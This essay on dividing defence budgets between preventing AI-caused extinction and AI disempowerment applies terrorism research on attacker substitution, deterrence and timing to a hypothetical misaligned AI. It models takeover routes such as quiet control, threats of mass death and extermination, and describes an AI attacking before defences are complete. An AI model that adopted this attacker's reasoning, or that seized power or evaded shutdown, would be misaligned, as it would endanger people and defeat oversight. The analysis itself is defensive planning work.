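Extinction would kill about 8 billion people and prevent every later generation from existing. Some philosophers think it would be exactly as bad as those deaths, while others think the loss of the future would make it far worse.

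The harm from disempowerment depends partly on how people would live. A commenter on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI* distinguishes two cases. In one, people receive less than 1 percent of the world's income but live well and are mostly treated kindly. In the other, AI keeps them permanently poor and oppressed. The commenter considers the first case acceptable and more likely.

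*Levels of Doom* argues that reasons to doubt extinction are beside the point if they don't make disempowerment any less likely and it is a similarly serious problem. It accepts that not everyone would consider disempowerment undesirable. Greenblatt thinks the future would probably be much less good under misaligned AI even if people survived, partly because of what the AI might do with resources beyond Earth.

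The possibility of recovery also matters. Disempowerment is permanent by definition, but people living through a loss of power could not be certain that it was permanent, whereas extinction would certainly be permanent.

The next table applies different values to the earlier illustration, in which a unit spent against extermination is always worth 1.0. The 35 percent weight is Greenblatt's estimate of the share of people who die in takeovers that stop short of extinction, and the other weights are invented.

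| What counts | Harm of disempowerment, if extinction is 1 | Value of a unit spent against disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths only, and nobody dies | 0 | 0 |
| Deaths only, and 35% of people die | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| The long-term future, of which 90% is lost | 0.9 | 1.08 |
| The same, with a 20% chance of recovery | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| The lives of people now alive, in conditions worse than death | 1.2 | 1.44 |

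A government that answers mainly to living voters may therefore prefer biodefence, while a foundation concerned with the distant future may prefer to protect human control, without either being wrong about AI. A chance of recovering from disempowerment makes it less harmful, which favours spending against extermination. But it also raises the value of backups and independent governments, which would make recovery possible.

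### Whether the split matters in practice

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt writes that it "probably shouldn't alter your actions much" whether a takeover has a 10 percent or a 90 percent chance of causing extinction.

The takeover example mostly supports this. We can count a 1 percent chance of extinction as one point of harm and assume that disempowerment is 0.8 times as bad. Halving a 20 percent chance of takeover then saves 8.2 points if extinction follows 10 percent of takeovers, and 9.8 points if it follows 90 percent. A ninefold change in the forecast share of takeovers that end in extinction therefore changes the value of preventing takeover by only about a fifth.

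The claim is weaker for people who think a comfortable disempowerment would not be very bad. If it is only 0.2 times as bad as extinction, the same change in the forecast raises the value of preventing takeover from 2.8 points to 9.2. The split between extinction and disempowerment also matters to anyone deciding whether to fund refuges, because the value of halving the chance of extinction after a takeover is always proportional to that chance.

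### Defences that may work only when complete

Some measures achieve little until they are almost finished. If 5 percent of robots have no locks, the AI may need only those, and one badly guarded copy of a model defeats the purpose of guarding the others. Food stores help even when incomplete, because each extra tonne feeds more people.

The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* offers a way to value work on all-or-nothing problems when nobody knows the cost of success to within a factor of ten. It assumes that, within a plausible range, each doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success. Suppose a system of robot locks would cost between $100 million and $10 billion. Spending $1 billion would then have a 50 percent chance of success, and another $100 million would add 2 percentage points.

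*Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains why a single best guess is misleading here. A planner who was sure that the locks would cost $1.05 billion would expect that last $100 million to guarantee success. But if the cost could plausibly be anywhere from $10 million to $100 billion, the same money would raise the chance of success by only 1 percentage point. A small chance can still justify the money when the stakes are this high, but planners should not expect their own contribution to be decisive.

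The essay also warns against multiplying averages when the factors are linked. For example, a coin toss might decide which of two puzzles you get, one that pays $1,000 but is almost impossible or one that pays $1 and is easy. The average prize is about $500 and the average chance of success is about a half, so multiplying them gives an expected reward of $250. The true figure is about $1, because the large prize never comes with a good chance of success.

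The factors in the marginal-value formula may be linked in a similar way. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that biological risk from AI is lowest in the worlds where the risk of AI takeover is highest. The faster AI improves, the less time people have to use it to make biological weapons before a superintelligence controls everything. Planners should therefore work out the value of each measure separately for fast and slow progress, then average the results.

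How far money moves a threshold is especially hard to estimate, but it may vary less than the other factors. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the progress from a given percentage increase in spending usually varies by only two or three orders of magnitude between the problems people analyse. 80,000 Hours' scoring system allows six orders of magnitude for how neglected a problem is and eight for its scale. If two measures respond equally well to a percentage increase, an extra $1 million does about 100 times as much for one with a $50 million budget as for one with a $5 billion budget.

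By this standard, many defences against AI look neglected. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in total for projects that protect society, according to Bengio and colleagues, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support. Companies tend to underinvest in defences because the benefits go to everybody. Governments could encourage more investment with tax credits, promises to buy finished products, or laws that make companies pay for the harm they cause.

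### Defence in depth

A budget large enough for several measures should probably not go to the single best one. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. The chance of extinction is

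*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that it then causes extinction.

Halving any one of *c*, *g* and *e* halves *p*, so it is best to strengthen the layer whose factor is cheapest to halve. Suppose *c* is 20 percent, *g* is 50 percent and *e* is 10 percent, which makes *p* 1 percent. Taking 5 percentage points off *e* lowers *p* to 0.5 percent, but taking 5 points off *c* lowers it only to 0.75 percent. A factor close to 100 percent may be too expensive to halve. For example, if a large asteroid strikes the Earth, people can do little to keep the damage local, so it is better to spend on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

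Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend funding all three layers because each layer costs more to improve once the cheapest improvements have been made. Suppose halving the chance that a layer fails costs $1 billion, and halving it again costs another $2 billion. Spending $3 billion on one layer cuts the risk to a quarter, while spending $1 billion on each layer cuts it to an eighth. A funder with only $1 billion gains nothing by spreading it across layers. Defence in depth is therefore better advice for governments and large foundations than for small donors.

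The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that experts on AI and biology also converged on layered defences: safeguards on AI models, screening of DNA orders, monitoring and incident response, and preparations that limit the damage when prevention fails.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues do not consider how to divide money between different risks, so their model must be changed to cover disempowerment as well. Preventing a takeover protects against both outcomes, but resilience to extermination means that some people survive, while resilience to disempowerment means that people can restore human government, for which they need working backups and armed forces the AI does not control. Prevention should therefore get a larger share than if extinction were the only concern. Resilience is also weaker against an AI than against an asteroid, because an AI can anticipate plans for surviving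 it.

The simple product also leaves out how layers depend on each other, as backups for different services do. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012. New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

### Forecasts and slow-to-build measures

A measure is useless against an attack that comes before it is ready, and some forecasts now leave very little time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Previously, even the most bullish of them had given only a 50 percent chance that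 AI able to replace the best AI researchers would arrive before 2029.

The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Their simpler methods date the superhuman researcher to between July 2027 and mid-2028. Their main model gives February 2027 when they keep only the runs that match the 1.7 figure.

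These forecasts have moved a lot within one year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that their forecasts had become only slightly shorter. Even their most aggressive model at that time gave the speed-up they inferred in November less than a 4 percent chance.

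Other experts also disagree about timing. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months, while the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others doubt such early dates. It would be risky to adopt a budget that makes sense only if one of these people is right.

The next table shows how much the dates matter by comparing a measure that takes one year to build with one that takes four. It uses invented chances that an AI capable of a successful attack arrives by the end of 2027 or 2030.

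| Forecast | Chance of such an AI by end of 2027 | Chance by end of 2030 | One-year measure ready in time | Four-year measure ready in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 50% | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| Late | 10% | 40% | 90% | 60% |
| Equal weight on each | 30% | 62.5% | 70% | 37.5% |

To be the better purchase, the four-year measure must do more than three times as much good per dollar under the early forecast, 1.5 times as much under the late one, and about 1.9 times as much if both get equal weight. Short forecasts therefore strengthen the case for respirators, drills with manual controls, rules for using suspect AI systems and plans for disconnecting data centres, and weaken the case for new bunkers, robot locks and the slowest biosecurity measures.

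Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights. That makes better security more urgent, but the effort to make SL5 possible is aiming for 2028 or 2029. In 2027, companies might do more good by removing spare copies of the weights and limiting how fast data can leave their servers than by waiting for SL5.

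Slow measures may still be worth starting, because an AI that can do research might need years more to build a robot army. But the extra time helps only if people stay in charge, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* they don't.

Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause together, or at least slow down substantially, until governments reach an international agreement. A pause would allow more time to finish every defence, whether it guards against extermination or disempowerment. Defenders would still have to use that time to build them, for example by stockpiling respirators and training people to run power stations by hand.

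## How an attacker's change of plan affects the division

The marginal-value formula treats the chance that an AI would pursue each outcome as fixed. But an AI that can see people's defences would choose its route accordingly, so spending against one route can make another more likely. This switch is called substitution. Nobody has seen an AI do it during a takeover, so the best evidence comes from research on terrorism.

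### Metal detectors and hijackings

US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors in January 1973, and airports elsewhere soon followed. Before that, terrorists and others hijacked an average of more than 16 aircraft a quarter worldwide. Hijackings fell immediately and stayed low.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, examined what happened to other kinds of attack. They used a statistical model and quarterly counts of each type of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988 to estimate how the types moved together over time, and how the counts changed when governments introduced any of six policies.

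Sandler (2003) reports in *Collective Action and Transnational Terrorism* that after the detectors arrived, there were 14 fewer hijackings per quarter, but almost 12 more hostage-takings of other kinds and 7 more assassinations. These increases total about 19 attacks per quarter, more than the fall in hijackings, although threats and incidents involving diplomats also became less common.

After the United States fortified its embassies in 1976, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter to just over three, but terrorists assassinated more diplomats and soldiers outside the embassies. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders compares terrorist groups to businesses, saying that they switch to a similar type of attack when one becomes harder.

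But the detectors were not the only change in the early 1970s. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, reports that the authorities caught every offender from 1973 to 1976, and that prison sentences from 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. Fear of prison may explain part of the fall in hijackings.

CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings at Airports* summarises a review of five studies, which together found about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds per period. The overall change was not statistically significant. Four of the studies used data from the same two decades, so the five are not independent tests. The evidence that attackers switch is fairly good, but it does not show whether switching cancels the whole benefit of a defence.

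### Powell's rule for a limited budget

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, works out how a government should protect several targets from an attacker who responds to its choices. Suppose the government spends *dᵢ* on target *i*. An attack there succeeds with probability *vᵢ*(*dᵢ*), which falls as spending rises, and success is worth *Gᵢ* to the attacker. The attacker's expected gain from that target is

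*Gᵢ* × *vᵢ*(*dᵢ*)

The attacker picks the target with the largest expected gain. Sandler and Siqueira (2008) explain in *Games and Terrorism* that the government should therefore divide its budget to make this largest gain as small as possible. It should spend first on the attacker's best option until that is no better than the second best, and then on both until they are no better than the third. Targets less attractive than these get nothing. A planner who assumes the attacker's habits will never change might keep protecting the favourite target after the attacker has lost interest in it.

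Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, shows that a government should look at the attacker's gains instead of its own losses, even when the two differ. If several targets are equally attractive to the attacker, the government can spend slightly more on the one it would most hate to lose, and the attacker will choose another. So if ruling people and exterminating them looked equally promising to an AI, a little extra protection against extermination could lead it to choose ruling them instead.

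Powell also considers measures that protect every target at once, such as border defences and intelligence. A government should spend on these until another dollar would do no more good there than on individual targets. Sandler similarly concludes from the data on terrorism that policies to reduce terrorists' resources are particularly effective, because they should reduce every kind of attack.

### Three routes to power

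Suppose an AI could gain power in three ways: by quietly winning people's trust, by threatening mass death (as in the scenario where an AI kills 1 percent of people to frighten the rest into submission), or by exterminating everyone. It values success by each route equally and tries the one most likely to work. The figures are invented.

| Defence | Quiet control | Threat of mass death | Extermination | The AI's choice |
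|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 50% | 30% | Quiet control, 60% |
| Against quiet control only | 40% | 50% | 30% | Threat, 50% |
| Against quiet control and threats | 40% | 40% | 30% | Either of these, 40% |
| More of the same | 20% | 20% | 30% | Extermination, 30% |
| Denying something all three need | 30% | 25% | 15% | Quiet control, 30% |

Defending only against quiet control cuts that plan's chance of success by 20 percentage points but lowers the AI's best chance by only 10, because the AI can switch to a more violent plan. If it then kills 1 percent of people, whether or not the rest surrender, about 80 million die in an attempt that would otherwise have killed nobody.

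The defence may still be worthwhile. If the harm of extinction is set at 1 and measured only by deaths, the extra deaths add 0.01 to the expected harm, and the lower chance of takeover subtracts 0.1 times the harm of disempowerment. The defence is then a net gain if disempowerment is more than a tenth as bad as extinction. But if the AI had to kill 10 percent of people to be believed, the defence would do net harm unless disempowerment were worse than extinction.

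*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) describes the general problem. A target can be "too secure" if protecting it pushes the attacker towards something more valuable. In Bier's model, a defender may do better to leave a target more vulnerable, even if extra protection is free. In this example, adding protection against pandemics would be better than leaving quiet control easy, since an AI that rules quietly may rule forever.

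Defending against both quiet control and threats lowers the AI's best chance of takeover to 40 percent. But if planners continue until each of those routes has a 20 percent chance of success, extermination becomes the AI's best option, at 30 percent. Denying the AI something it needs for every route also lowers its best chance to 30 percent, but it would then choose to rule people instead of killing them. The chance of takeover is the same under both policies, but a takeover under the first would kill far more people.

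The value of a shared measure depends on the size of the budget. Suppose one unit of money takes one percentage point off the AI's chance of success by one route. Lowering its best chance from 60 to 50 percent costs 10 units, because only the chance by quiet control has to be lowered. Getting from 50 to 30 percent costs another 40, and after that each point costs 3 units, one for each route. With a small budget, a measure that takes a point off all three routes brings little extra benefit over a specialised one. With a budget large enough to bring the three routes level, it could be worth paying up to three times as much for the shared measure.

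Secure data centres are the clearest example, at least before an attack begins. Limits on robots are a weaker example, because an attacker could use people to do the work on the two routes that leave people alive.

Separate budgets make these mistakes more likely. Bier finds that defenders who each protect only their own target spend too much in total, because each benefits from pushing the attacker towards somebody else. A cybersecurity agency might count it as a success if an AI gave up hacking, even if the AI then turned to disease, which is the health ministry's responsibility. Countries could also push an attacker towards each other. One body should therefore compare all the routes before dividing the money.

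### When a weaker AI kills more people

In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt expects weaker AIs to kill a larger share of people because they would find it harder to be nearly certain of winning without doing so. Defences make an AI weaker relative to people, so they could make takeover less likely but increase the number of deaths in each attempt.

Carter's *When terrorism is evidence of state success* finds a similar pattern in a model of groups that want territory. States usually concentrate on deterring guerrilla campaigns, which could take land from them. The states best able to fight such groups therefore suffer the most terrorism, which the groups can still carry out. By analogy, closing off the quiet routes to power might lead to more violent attempts, even if the defences were working. That is a reason to build up biodefence at the same time as defences against quiet control.

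The comparison with terrorists has limits, because an AI's aims may rule out some routes altogether. If keeping people alive were one of its main aims, it would not turn to extermination, however well people guarded the other routes. Greenblatt doubts that a very slight preference for human survival would prevent killings during the takeover itself.

An AI may also have reasons to keep people alive, as allies while it secures its position or as workers. If it still needed workers, its best chance in the fourth row of the table would be 20 percent instead of 30, and deterring it from ruling people would not lead it to exterminate them. Until AI can maintain itself, a switch from quiet control to threats is a more pressing danger than a switch to extermination.

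Attackers do not always replace one method with another. Enders and Sandler also found complements, meaning types of attack that rise and fall together. An AI might need quiet influence over laboratories before it could threaten anyone with a disease, in which case guarding against that influence would also hinder the threat.

### Whether visible readiness deters an AI

The analysis so far assumes that the AI always attacks and changes only its route. Gruetzemacher hopes that resilience will also deter it from trying, but that requires a credible threat of emergency shutdown. The threat fails if the AI expects leaders to back down for fear of starving their own people. It would also be weak if officials did not know which machines to unplug, as in RAND's exercise.

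In Bier's model, an attacker attacks only if its best expected gain is higher than its opportunity cost, which is the value of what it gives up by attacking. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to an AI, a failed one is worth nothing, and continued peace is worth 50. The AI attacks if its best chance of success is 60 percent but not if it is 40 percent. If peace is worth only 10, it attacks in both cases. Cutting the chance from 60 to 40 percent therefore deters only an AI that values peace at between 40 and 60.

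Deterrence works only on an AI that knows about the defences, cares about failing and would lose little by waiting. The first condition is probably the easiest to meet, since AI systems learn from public text and many can search the internet. However, an AI could misjudge how well the defences work.

The other two conditions are less certain. Sandler reports that tougher American laws in 1984 had no measurable effect on terrorism against US targets, partly because some terrorists were ready to die. An AI that wanted something quickly and did not mind what happened to it afterwards might be just as hard to deter. An AI also has little reason to wait if people will soon replace it with one that has different aims, because it would gain almost nothing from peace. AI companies replace their models often, so this may be common.

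Deterrence also has to work on every dangerous AI. If there were ten, and readiness had an independent 80 percent chance of deterring each one, the chance of deterring all ten would be 11 percent.

People can also make peace more attractive. In the example, an AI that values peace at 10 attacks unless its best chance of success is below 10 percent. If a credible promise, perhaps to store the model instead of deleting it, raised that value to 35, defences that cut its best chance to 30 percent would be enough to deter it. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs are especially likely to accept deals with people. Bier suggests that when there are too many targets to protect, making the alternatives to attacking more valuable may do more good than hardening individual targets.

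An attacker is easiest to deter while it is weak. In a model by Hausken and Zhuang (2011), a government facing a terrorist group with few resources attacks those resources until the group gives up, and spends nothing on defending the target. The equivalent for AI would be to take away a suspect system's unauthorised money and computing power before it has much of either.

### The risk of an earlier attempt

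A defence still under construction gives an AI a reason to hurry. Suppose an AI has a 50 percent chance of success today. In a year its chance will be 80 percent if people do nothing, or 30 percent if they finish new defences. If it waits, there is a 10 percent chance that people discover and stop it first.

| Defence programme | What the AI does | Chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | Waits a year, then attacks | 72% |
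| Announced a year in advance | Attacks now | 50% |
| Hidden until complete | Waits a year, then attacks | 27% |

Announcing the programme provokes an immediate attack but still makes a takeover less likely than doing nothing. This holds whenever the AI judges its chances correctly and cares only about success, because it would have waited for better odds if left alone. Fear of provoking an AI is therefore a poor reason not to build defences.

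With an early attack, however, people lose the year in which they might have made the AI safe, and a weaker AI may kill more of them. Defences that threaten something an AI values might also lead it to attack when it otherwise never would have.

Attackers sometimes change their timing. After the United States bombed Libya in 1986, terrorists attacked more American and British targets, partly by bringing forward attacks they had planned for later. The number of attacks returned to its old level within months. But those terrorists were protesting against the raid, so the case is weak evidence of how an attacker would react to a defence that was nearly ready.

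The best response to this risk is to finish defences before any AI has a good chance of success. Where that is impossible, governments should start with measures they can complete quickly and bring related ones into effect at the same time. If they close one route a year before the others, an AI can switch to a route that is still open and has a reason to act before that one closes too.

### Which defences to publicise

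Bier concludes that a defender usually gains by making its defences public. An attacker that knows which targets are well protected may choose a less valuable one or give up, whereas a secret defence cannot influence that choice. Sandler and Siqueira point out that officials don't always understand this.

The advice to publicise defences suits those that are finished and work even if the AI knows all about them. A government could publish the size of its respirator stockpile, the results of power companies' manual drills and the fact that chip permits expire unless a person renews them. Realistic public tests would be more convincing than announcements. Bluffing is risky, because an AI that discovered one empty warehouse might also doubt that the others were full.

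Some details should stay secret because they would help an AI defeat the defence. These include shutdown codes, the locations of refuges, the signs investigators use to recognise a hidden AI, and any weaknesses engineers have not yet repaired. A government can announce that it has many refuges without saying where they are.

Whether to hide completion dates is a harder question. The example favours hiding them, but this is difficult because legislatures debate budgets in public, contractors advertise for staff, and an AI that helps to plan the work would know the schedule. Secrecy also makes it harder for outside experts to find faults. For large programmes, governments should probably assume that an AI will learn the completion date, and watch suspect systems most closely in the months before it.
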